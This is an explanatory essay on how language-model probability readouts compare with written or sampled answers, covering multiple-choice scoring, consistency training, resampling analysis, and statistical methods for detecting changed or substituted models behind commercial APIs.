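Most chatbot users see sampled text, which can disagree with a probability readout even when neither contains a mistake. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses this for tests of whether models use the wrong pronouns for people. Some of these tests compare the probabilities of pronouns in a fixed sentence, and others check the pronouns in text the model generates. In its formal analysis, the lowest possible rate of disagreement depends on how probable the top token is. For example, if "they" has a probability of 0.6 where the pronoun belongs, a probability test that takes the top token will record "they", but 40 per cent of sampled texts will have something else there. The analysis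 assumes that every token is a whole word and ignores capitalisation and formatting, although formatting has caused much of the disagreement in practice.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

In 2024, researchers measured the disagreement between models' probabilities and their written answers on multiple-choice tests. Evaluators usually scored these tests with a first-token readout, which compares the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the reply and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This suited early models, whose free text was often hard to interpret. But models trained to follow instructions write proper replies, which may begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead of an option letter.

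Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two kinds of answer in six such models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions on public issues and the exam questions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and decoded greedily. They tried four instructions. The first three were increasingly strict, from "select ONE of the listed options" to a demand that the reply start with a single letter, and the fourth showed the model an example of the format.

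On the survey questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's first-token answer differed from its written answer in up to 66.2 per cent of cases. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, since the smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the questions, but many mismatches did not involve a refusal. Asking the models to start their answers with a letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

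Showing the model an example of the format, which was meant to make the first token usable, often made the first token agree less with the written answer. The example ended in "Answer: C", and this shifted the first-token probabilities toward C. With the example, the largest Llama 2 model ranked C first about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

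On MMLU, Wang and colleagues could also compare accuracy. They told the models to give only a single letter.

| Model | Answers that differ (%) | Accuracy from text (%) | Accuracy from first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
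| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first-token readout and the written answers differed on more than half of the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. Most of the disagreements left the score unchanged, because they swapped one wrong answer for another or because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Two readouts can therefore have similar scores while disagreeing on many questions, and only a question-by-question comparison will show this. The same model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there, but the first-token readout still assigned it a letter each time.

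*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by members of the same team, found some mundane causes of the mismatch. Llama 2 models always started their replies with a space token, and Google's Gemma 7B usually started by repeating "Answer:". Gemma's first-token and written answers differed on 56.8 per cent of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 30.2 per cent when scored by the first token and 50.8 per cent when scored by the text. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma helped only slightly.

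The follow-up also tested which kind of answer changed more when the options were reordered. It measured change by entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if it gives four answers equally often. First-token answers changed more than written ones for Gemma (0.87 bits against 0.56) and for the smallest Llama 2 model (1.04 against 0.68). For Mistral 7B, which usually did begin its written answer with the option's letter, the entropy was 0.52 for both. When the researchers added typing errors instead, Mistral's first-token answers varied slightly less than its written answers (0.32 against 0.34), partly because the written answers sometimes contained a refusal or a claim that no option was correct.

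Steadiness doesn't prove that the written answer is the right one to record. But the first-token answers were less steady than the written ones only in the models with high mismatch rates, where a space or the word "Answer" was also a likely first token. In such cases the readout ranks letters that the model was unlikely to write in that position. A low covered mass would probably have revealed many of these cases.

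Covered mass can't reveal every mismatch between the probabilities and the written reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes misalignment, where the reply opens with something other than a letter, from misinterpretation, where it opens with a letter that isn't meant as an answer. For example, "A careful reading suggests C" begins with the token "A", so the covered mass may be high and the recorded answer still wrong. The paper proposes output prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply, such as "The correct option is", and reads the probabilities at the next position.

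Prefilling makes it much more likely that a letter is an answer, but it also prevents the model from opening with a refusal. On the survey questions, it would have replaced the refusals that made up about half of the smallest Llama 2 model's replies with letters. A researcher who wants to know which option the model would favour if it had to choose may accept that, but prefilling is a poor way to find out what users would see.

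These mismatch rates were measured on models from 2023 and early 2024. More recent models can follow a format closely, as Kimi-K3 did in the prompt-injection study by Dong and colleagues. But a small difference in format can still produce a false result.

### A missing bracket that looked like an effect of training

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies models that change their answers when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training is meant to stop this by training the model to answer the same way with and without the hint. The researchers applied four versions of it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how often a hint at a wrong option made a model give that option on questions it otherwise got right. They used 1,703 items, each with and without a hint, and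 asked for a single letter as the answer.

One of the four versions uses bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model on prompts with hints, using its answers to the same prompts without hints as targets. Another uses activation consistency training (ACT), which instead trains the model to bring its hidden states on prompts with hints closer to those on the same prompts without hints.

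At first, Gupta and colleagues read the answers from the first token's probabilities. For each letter, they added up the probabilities of its plain single-token forms and took the letter with the highest sum. But Llama often answers "(B)", and its tokenizer has a single token for the opening bracket plus the letter, "(B". The sums left out these tokens. This readout disagreed with the written answers on 6.9 per cent of test prompts for the original Llama model, 19.7 per cent after BCT and 11.6 per cent after ACT.

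A readout that leaves out the token the model writes could create a false effect. Suppose the hint names B, and the model gives "(C" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.15 and "C" 0.10. The model writes "(C)", so it has not followed the hint. But the readout compares only "B" and "C", picks B, and counts the model as having followed the hint.

The share of affected prompts almost tripled after BCT, so the error did not cancel out in the comparison of Llama before and after training. It made BCT seem to increase how often Llama followed unfamiliar kinds of hint. In the written answers, the rate was 0.421 both before and after, with an estimated change of −0.0005 (95 per cent interval −0.040 to 0.039). Gupta and colleagues had predicted in writing that every version of the training would lower this rate. The prediction failed under the first readout and passed under the corrected one by only 0.0005,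 which is effectively no change.

Adding the "(B" tokens to the sums did not solve the problem for BCT, because the letter with the largest sum can differ from the one greedy decoding would write. If "A" has a probability of 0.40, "B" 0.30 and "(B" 0.25, B has the larger sum, at 0.55, but the model writes A.

The sum would be right for sampled replies, 55 per cent of which would begin with a form of B. To predict greedy text, Gupta and colleagues instead compared the most probable form of each letter and broke exact ties the same way greedy decoding does. In the example, B's most probable form has 0.30 and A has 0.40, so the readout now gives A.

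They also required a first-token readout to match the written answer on at least 97 per cent of test prompts. With the maximum rule, all 24 trained and untrained versions of Llama matched on at least 99 per cent. On Gemma, the old summing rule failed for 8 of 33 versions, the worst of which matched on 95.6 per cent, so they used the maximum for those too. When they later trained the models further on ordinary instructions, the first-token readout failed again, and they went back to the written answers.

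Their main test results all use written answers. They used the first-token readout mainly for experiments that needed many answers or changed the network's internal activations. One of these experiments combined 400 questions, six wordings of the hint and four positions in the prompt, and tested each of the 9,600 combinations with both right and wrong hints.

The figure of 97 per cent is a judgement. Three per cent of the 3,406 test prompts is about 100, and the disagreements could all fall in the group that decides a result. For example, only 216 of the test questions used the kind of hint that appeared in training. In the experiment with four hint positions, the researchers checked agreement separately at each position and found at least 99 per cent at all four, but only for some of the trained models. For comparison, merging the trained changes into 16-bit weights, which mostly affects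 rounding, altered between 0.9 and 7.6 per cent of the written answers.

Running the check separately for each trained model matters more than the threshold. If Gupta and colleagues had checked only the original Llama model, they would have underestimated the problem, because the first readout was right on 93.1 per cent of prompts for that model.

Written answers can also be misread. Two kinds of hint in this study put a series of worked examples before the real question. Both models often answered every example in turn, so a program that read the first line picked up the answer to the first example. The researchers let the models write 128 tokens instead of 16 and looked for the answer to the real question. This lowered the original Gemma model's average rate of following unfamiliar hints from 0.596 to 0.546. Correcting the first-token readout had lowered the same average only from 0.602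 to 0.596, so misreading the text caused the larger error for this model.

For one of these kinds of hint, in which a small square marked an answer, the original Llama model's rate depended almost entirely on how the researchers handled replies that listed several answers. The rate was 0.284 under their chosen rule, but it would have been 0.065 if they had counted such lists as no answer, and 0.539 if they had dropped the cases where the list ended before the real question. A first-token readout can't be corrected by changing how lists are handled, because the first token is part of an answer to the wrong question. The researchers left these two kinds of hint out of their first-token measurements.

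The same difficulty had arisen with text in the 2024 studies. Searching the replies for the option letters classified only 55 per cent of survey answers correctly, so the researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier that was 99 per cent accurate. A written answer is closer than a probability to what a user sees, but it must be classified before it can be used as data, and the classification method must also be checked.

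### Opening words and reasoning

In all of these tests, the model was asked to answer with a letter straight away. When a model is free to explain its answer, it usually starts with a word such as "First" rather than a letter.

Kim and No found that forcing a model to use an improbable opener barely lowered its score in mathematics. They repeated the experiment on nine combinations of model and problem set, and the twentieth-ranked opener never scored more than 6.3 percentage points below the first. The most extreme case was the instruction-trained Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. It solved 96.66 per cent of the problems with its most probable opener, which had an average probability of 0.995, and 96.63 per cent with the twentieth, which had a probability of about three in ten million.

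The base version of the same model, without instruction training, had weaker but more informative preferences among openers. Its accuracy fell from 70.01 per cent with the first-ranked opener to 55.30 per cent with the twentieth. Reading the instruction-trained model's probability of 0.995 as confidence in the answer would be badly misleading.

These figures are averages over many problems, so the opener could still affect the answer to a particular one. Kim and No found that different openers led to different solutions, though these succeeded about equally often. When they removed the first token and compared the meaning of the remaining text, replies with varied openers differed more from one another than ordinary samples did.

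When a model reasons before answering, the answer comes even later, sometimes thousands of tokens after the first. Researchers can tell the model to answer without reasoning, but this measures something it may rarely do in normal use. Gupta and colleagues replaced the instruction to reason with one to answer directly. They list this as a limitation because BCT and one of the other methods were designed for models that reason first.

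Another way is to let the model finish its reasoning and then read the probabilities of the options. By then the context contains the model's conclusion. If the reasoning ends with "so the shop made a loss of 3%", a probability of 0.99 for the matching option mostly shows that the model can find that option in the list. It doesn't measure how likely the model was to reach that conclusion.

### Resampling from the middle of a reply

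A researcher can estimate how often the model gives each answer by sampling many replies and counting the answers. With a hundred replies, the standard error of each answer's share is at most five percentage points. The shares show whether the answer was still undetermined when the reply began, but not where in the text it was determined.

Forking Paths Analysis, a method by Bigelow and colleagues, looks for that place. It starts from one complete reply and records the most probable alternatives at every token. At each position, it keeps the text up to that point, inserts each alternative in turn, and samples several new endings. A further prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is:", extracts the final answer from each. The method then weights the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. In simplified form, the probability of ending with answer a, as seen from position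 t, is

o_t(a) = Σ_w p(w) × s_w(a)

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and s_w(a) is the share of endings after w that give answer a.

For example, suppose two tokens are possible at some position. The first has a probability of 0.7, and 90 per cent of its completions give answer D. The second has a probability of 0.3, and 20 per cent of its completions give D. The overall probability of D is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for other answers. Greedy decoding takes the first token and will probably end at D, but the text won't show that the model had a 0.31 chance of answering differently.

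*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B. In one problem, a book sold for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the answer a 3 per cent profit. It then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows" and ended with a 3 per cent loss. Resampling showed that the word "loss" sharply shifted the likely outcome from the correct answer to the wrong one. The final answer alone would suggest that the model couldn't do the calculation, but much of the error came from that one word.

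The researchers also tried to steer the model's answer. They computed the average difference between hidden states in replies that reached a given answer and in replies that did not, and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote. This often steered the model to the correct answer before the word "loss" but almost never after it. Across positions, steering success correlated moderately (0.57) with the probability that the model would have reached the correct answer without steering.

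The main drawback is that analysing a single reply takes on the order of millions of tokens, so Zur and colleagues studied steering on only four problems, chosen because the model was uncertain about them. To avoid resampling, they also tried to predict the outcome probabilities from the hidden state at each position. At one of the middle layers, their probes had an average error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of 0.11 over ten problems, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

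Probes trained on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, on the same text reached 0.19. Most of the information the probes used was therefore available from the text, though Llama's hidden states seemed to add something about where its reply was heading. The evidence for this addition is thin, because Gemma-2-2B is a smaller model, which could account for some of the gap. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than on new problems, so a probe could do well partly because it was trained on neighbouring positions with nearly the same outcome.

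## Can readouts identify a model or detect that it has changed?

Customers of an online language model service cannot inspect the model's weights. The provider might have swapped in a cheaper model, updated the old one, or quantised it (stored each weight in fewer bits to save money). *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights.

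Readouts suit this problem because nobody has to interpret them. A readout only has to stay the same, within known limits, while the model stays the same, and change when the model changes. For example, if a model asked for a random number nearly always answers 47, and a service sold under that model's name nearly always answers 42, we can tell that something is different without knowing why the original model answers 47.

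### Why identical requests get different probabilities

The limits have to allow for rounding, which makes an unchanged model's probabilities vary slightly with the order in which numbers are added. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, whole numbers just above 256 are spaced two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A 32-bit format makes such errors smaller and rarer, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows, but does not remove them.

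When identical requests return different probabilities, the main cause is the changing load on the server. The software processes requests in batches, and for a batch of fixed shape it can give the same result every time. But when the batch size changes, Hydari and Iqbal explain, the software may divide up the sums differently. One customer's probabilities therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Providers may also send successive requests to different GPUs (graphics chips). Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed only controls sampling. Another popular explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of calculations at once and sums the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this as the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab points out that a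 typical forward pass usually contains no such additions.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four models on single GPUs, placed each test question in a batch with other random questions, and recorded the standard deviation and range of every token's probability. The variation was similar across models, substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1.

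The softmax function accounts for most of this pattern. If rounding moves one token's logit by a small amount ε, its probability p moves by about p(1 − p)ε. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.001 when p is 0.999. The token's log-probability, however, moves by about (1 − p)ε, which does not shrink for rare tokens. A rare token's probability can therefore look steady even when its log-probability is as noisy as any other token's.

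A researcher can find the noise floor, the range of distances between readouts of an unchanged model, by measuring the same model twice, calculating the distance between the two readouts, and repeating this many times. A larger distance is evidence that the model has changed, provided the repeated measurements covered the service's normal operating conditions. Ten requests sent within one quiet minute may share the same batch size and so understate the noise.

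### Testing one token's log-probabilities

The cheapest of these methods, the log-probability tracking that Chauvin and colleagues run for 14 cents a year per model, sends the prompt "x" and requests one token of reply. A full test uses ten such responses from each of two occasions. If a token is missing from one response's list of top tokens, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that list. It then averages each token's log-probability over the ten responses and compares the averages:

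S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are token i's averages on the two occasions and n is the number of different tokens that appeared.

A permutation test shows whether S is larger than noise would produce. It pools the 20 responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the real S should be typical of the values from the random splits.

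The number of possible splits limits how small the p-value can be, so the test needs a minimum number of repeats. With three responses a side there are only 20 ways to split them, and swapping the two groups gives the same S, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. The minimum is about 0.03 with four a side and about one in 92,000 with ten. More repeats also make the averages steadier. If the responses vary independently, an average of ten has about a third of the random variation of a single response.

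To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are fine-tuned on 1 to 512 conversations, with one training step per conversation. Others have some of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The team applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to produce realistic noise.

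Across all the versions, log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.915 for telling altered versions from the original. Repeatedly testing the model on 100 algebra questions gave 0.878, and comparing sampled texts of 50 tokens gave 0.670. The confidence intervals for 0.915 and 0.878 overlap widely, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions, but it costs less than one two-thousandth as much.

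Chauvin and colleagues report that the method detects a single step of fine-tuning. It can do so with an unrelated prompt like "x" because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network. A 33-token prompt raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

How far one training step moves a model's weights depends on the kind of training. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full set of weights, was hard to detect for every method in the comparison. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one LoRA step moved them 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. It took 256 LoRA steps to move the weights about as far as one ordinary step. The claim that the test can detect a single step therefore applies to ordinary fine-tuning at the learning rate used in this benchmark, and a provider could train a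 model with LoRA for much longer before the test detected the change.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Most endpoints return only text, and a one-token greedy reply usually stays the same when the model changes slightly. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) address this by searching for prompts on which two tokens are already tied as the most likely next token.

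Suppose only two tokens matter, and the first one's logit is higher by d. At temperature T, the first token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

If the tokens are tied, d is 0 and p is 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose a small change in the weights raises d to 0.01. At T = 1, p rises only to 0.5025, and detecting the change would take well over 100,000 samples. At T = 0.001, p rises to 0.99995, so a token that was sampled half the time is now sampled almost every time. If d had started at 2, p at the low temperature would have been almost exactly 1 both before and after the change.

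The general result follows from comparing the shift in p with the randomness of sampling. A change of δ in d moves p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, while the standard deviation of a single sample is √(p(1 − p)). Squaring the ratio gives a signal-to-noise measure:

p(1 − p) × δ² / T²

At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 as T falls, so the measure grows without limit. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−d/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so the measure falls to zero. The paper proves this for any number of tokens and almost any direction the weights might move.

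Exact ties between logits are fairly common in practice, although they should almost never occur because logits are continuous. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to variation between identical requests. This method depends on that variation, which other methods have to average out. A service with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would always settle a tie the same way at temperature zero, so the search described next would find nothing.

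To find tied prompts, the method sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any whose first output token varies. Nine open-weight models each had between 105 and 1,182 such prompts among 20,000 candidates. The researchers collect 50 reference answers for each prompt they keep. Later checks use five prompts with three answers each.

Three answers would be too few for a single prompt. If two tokens are equally likely and the monitor raises an alarm whenever one of them fails to appear, three answers will all be the same token a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm. With eight answers, the false alarm rate falls below 1 per cent. Using several prompts costs less than taking many answers to one. In the experiments, ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than 50 answers to one. The researchers used the average total variation distance across prompts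 as their score.

On an extended version of TinyChange, this gave an AUROC of 0.90, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67. These figures are good for so few tokens, but an AUROC of 0.87 means that an unchanged model looks more altered than a changed one in 13 per cent of comparisons, so a single alarm is a reason to take more samples.

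Each endpoint also needs its own search for prompts with tied answers. A prompt that produced a tie on one model was hardly more likely than others to produce one on a different model, though it was more likely to produce one on the same model at another provider. With 1,000 candidate prompts, the search found at least one tie on 73 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

### One-word answers as a fingerprint

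Change detection compares an endpoint's current readouts with its earlier ones. A customer who doubts that the endpoint ever served the right model needs a reference copy of that model from a trusted source and a readout that differs clearly between models.

Bruckner gave 165 models on OpenRouter ten simple requests with one-word answers, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100, pick a favourite colour or flip a coin. He made each request in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 combinations, and switched off any separate reasoning. Each model answered each combination 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if it was expensive. The share of each answer estimates its probability, so the method recovers part of the next-token distribution without log-probabilities. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44 in total.

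Models are poor at answering randomly. In half of the combinations, the most common answer made up at least 71 per cent of the responses. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53.

Bruckner also tested each combination three times at temperature zero. Within one provider, 90.4 per cent of the combinations gave the same answer every time. Pooling providers lowered this to 84.5 per cent, because providers of the same model often gave greedy answers that were stable but different from each other.

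The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers, averaged over the combinations. To estimate the noise floor, Bruckner split each model's answers into alternate halves and compared them. The median distance was 0.140 between halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Much of the 0.140 must come from small samples. If an answer can take k values and each half has n answers, chance alone produces a divergence of about (k − 1)/(4n ln 2) bits when n is much larger than k. With five possible values and 15 answers in each half, that is about 0.10 bits. Four times as many answers would reduce it to about 0.024 bits.

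To verify a model, a customer accepts the provider's claim if the distance is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold means accepting fewer false claims but rejecting more honest ones. The equal error rate, at which the share of honest claims rejected equals the share of false claims accepted, was 7.3 per cent with all 40 combinations. It rose to 10.6 per cent with eight combinations (about 120 queries) and to 23.3 per cent with one.

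An error rate of 7.3 per cent is low enough for screening but too high to justify accusing a provider. If one endpoint in ten were serving the wrong model, about four in ten of the endpoints that failed the test would be serving the right one. The test may also be harder in practice than in the study. The study's false claims paired each model with every other model in the census, whereas a dishonest provider would more likely substitute a close relative or a compressed copy. The two halves of each model's answers also came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the median distance rose to 0.227, and the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

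Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that Bruckner compared were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. He describes such pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which is an overstatement because 95 per cent of pairs of different models are further apart than this cut-off. By contrast, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of the same model's answers.

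### Tracing a model's lineage

The same kind of comparison can suggest which public model a developer started from. Bruckner's nearest match belonged to the right family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied lineage with more prompts and full access to the weights. They chose 250 unfinished statements in advance, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and ran each of 32 open-weight models once on each statement. From each run they kept the text of the 20 highest-ranked tokens and ignored their probabilities and order.

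Wu and colleagues compared two models by Jaccard overlap, the number of strings that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 that share ten strings have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap comes from common tokens that rank highly after almost anything. To estimate this, they compared one model's list for a statement with the other model's list for a different statement, and subtracted that overlap. In their main analysis, they ranked tokens by multiplying the hidden state from just before the end of the network by the unembedding matrix.

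| Relationship between two models | Overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different sizes | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The researchers shuffled the lineage labels among the models 10,000 times, and the gap between related and unrelated pairs was almost never as large as the real one. The AUROC for separating same-lineage pairs from other pairs was 0.86. It rose to 0.90 with the ordinary output tokens and was 0.87 with only the top five, which is the lowest limit among commercial services.

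On 26 of the models, the overlap of the top tokens had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.765 for a measure based on the full probabilities, even though the overlap uses less information. Fine-tuning may change the probabilities of the top tokens more than it changes which tokens are at the top, though the study does not test this.

The models in the first row of the table, which were trained separately on the same text, resembled each other at least as much as fine-tuned models resembled their bases, so a high overlap does not prove that one developer copied another's weights. Both rows rest on only three pairs.

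Finding the exact base model was also difficult. Wu and colleagues tested five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning public Qwen and Llama models. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first once and second four times. When they removed the true base from the candidates, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases, so a plausible top match does not show that the true base is among the candidates.

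TokenPrint is a poor way to catch a provider that has compressed a model, because the fingerprint barely changes. An 8-bit version of one model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and two 4-bit versions had overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82 with their originals. The highest overlap between two different models was 0.81, between a Qwen model and its instruction-trained version.

### Suspected changes at real providers

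Chauvin and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. A year of hourly tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint, so they compared neighbouring windows of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

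They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but could not confirm what had happened. Two of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes did not reply, and two others would not give details. At one endpoint the printed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. New weights, a new hidden instruction and new server software can all change the log-probabilities, and S is a single number that does not identify which of these caused the change.

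The near-tie method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Without the notice, the tied prompts would have shown only that something had changed.

A reliably detected change may also be too small to matter. One step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation shifts the log-probabilities after "x", but it may not change any reply in a way a customer would notice. Checking this requires testing the model on the customer's own tasks, and concluding that the model's dispositions have changed requires prompts chosen to test them.

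Log-probability tracking found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but that result covers only the first token after the prompt "x". If a provider shortened its replies by making the token that ends a reply more likely, the first token might not change. A provider could also recognise a test prompt and send it to the genuine model.

Intermittent faults are also easy to miss. Chauvin and colleagues mention errors in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault affected requests independently at that rate, three samples would all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and ten samples 17 per cent of the time, no matter how sensitive the prompt was.

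## Can readouts show what training or context has done to a model's behaviour?

A researcher can detect a change just by measuring the distance between two readouts. Interpreting the change is harder, because the researcher has to connect particular words with a trait, such as "tired" with depression, and then show that the trait has changed and not just the words.

### Training a model to make depressed choices

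Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to choose as a depressed person might. Another language model wrote 1,000 everyday scenarios with four numbered responses each, two of them healthy and two based on symptoms of depression in DSM-5, a standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis. In response to a party invitation, for example, one depressed option was to stay away to avoid bringing everyone down. The models learned to output only the number of a depressed response. Milano and Marocco used a second set of scenarios in the same way for paranoia, and they trained a "healthy" version of each model to pick the healthy responses.

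The researchers then looked for effects on ordinary language, using ten openings from the Rotter Incomplete Sentence Blank, a psychological test in which people finish phrases such as "I feel". For each opening, they took the 1,000 most probable next tokens from each version of the model, healthy and depressed, combined the two lists, renormalised the probabilities and calculated how far apart the versions were. For example, the healthy version's top words after "I feel" were "grateful" (0.40), "excited" (0.09) and "good" (0.02), while the depressed version's were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04).

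The versions also differed, but less, on unrelated factual openings such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, with 95 per cent intervals.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the psychological test | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) |
| Factual openings | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |

Uncertainty about how a model would continue other prompts depends on how many prompts were tested. Milano and Marocco argue that ten prompts are more informative than they sound because each comparison covers a whole distribution, but the thousand probabilities after "I feel" don't show what would follow a different prompt. For Llama, the intervals overlap, and if each group had ten prompts, the gap between the two averages has a p-value of about 0.08. The gap is clearer for Qwen, and for both models when measured by Kullback–Leibler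 divergence. Ten prompts are enough to show that the training changed how these sentences continue, but they are too few and too alike to support the paper's claim that it changed the model's outlook in general.

The paper also attributes the divergence mainly to negative words that became more probable, such as "tired" and "alone", which doesn't fit the Kullback–Leibler formula. In the direction the paper uses, from healthy (p) to depressed (q), each token contributes p log(p/q), which is negative for a word that became more probable. The large positive contributions come from words that became less probable. If "nothing", at 0.04, was the depressed version's third most probable word, "grateful" must have fallen from 0.40 to 0.04 or less. That drop contributes at least 0.92 in natural-log units, compared with Llama's average divergence of 0.88 over the ten openings.

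Both versions had extra training, so the difference in how likely they are to produce "grateful" may be due as much to the healthy version's training as to the depressed version's. Practice at choosing resilient responses may have made the word so likely in the healthy version. Comparing each version with the original model would separate the two effects.

### A trait or a tone of voice

Milano and Marocco trained two more versions of Qwen as controls, one to choose responses at random and the other to choose negative responses unrelated to the diagnostic criteria. They gave all five versions questionnaires for depression and paranoia, and recorded the average probability of the answers that indicate each condition.

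| Qwen trained to choose | Depression | Paranoia | Divergence on the ten openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Negative responses of any kind | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

(The paper doesn't make clear what the last column compares each version with. It can't be the healthy version throughout, since that version's distance from itself would be zero.)

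Training on random choices moved the sentence completions about two-thirds as far as training on depressed choices did, so much of the distance may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Training on generally negative choices moved them almost as far as training on depressed ones, and the two intervals overlap heavily, so the distance on the ten openings can't distinguish a depressed model from a merely negative one. The paranoia questionnaire does distinguish them (0.26 against 0.66), which is the study's best evidence that the training produced something more specific than general negativity.

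However, the questionnaires closely resemble the training. The models had been trained to choose bleaker responses from numbered lists, and on the depression questionnaire they chose among numbered statements of increasing severity. The readout compared only the probabilities of the valid answer digits, so a model that would have refused to answer still received a score.

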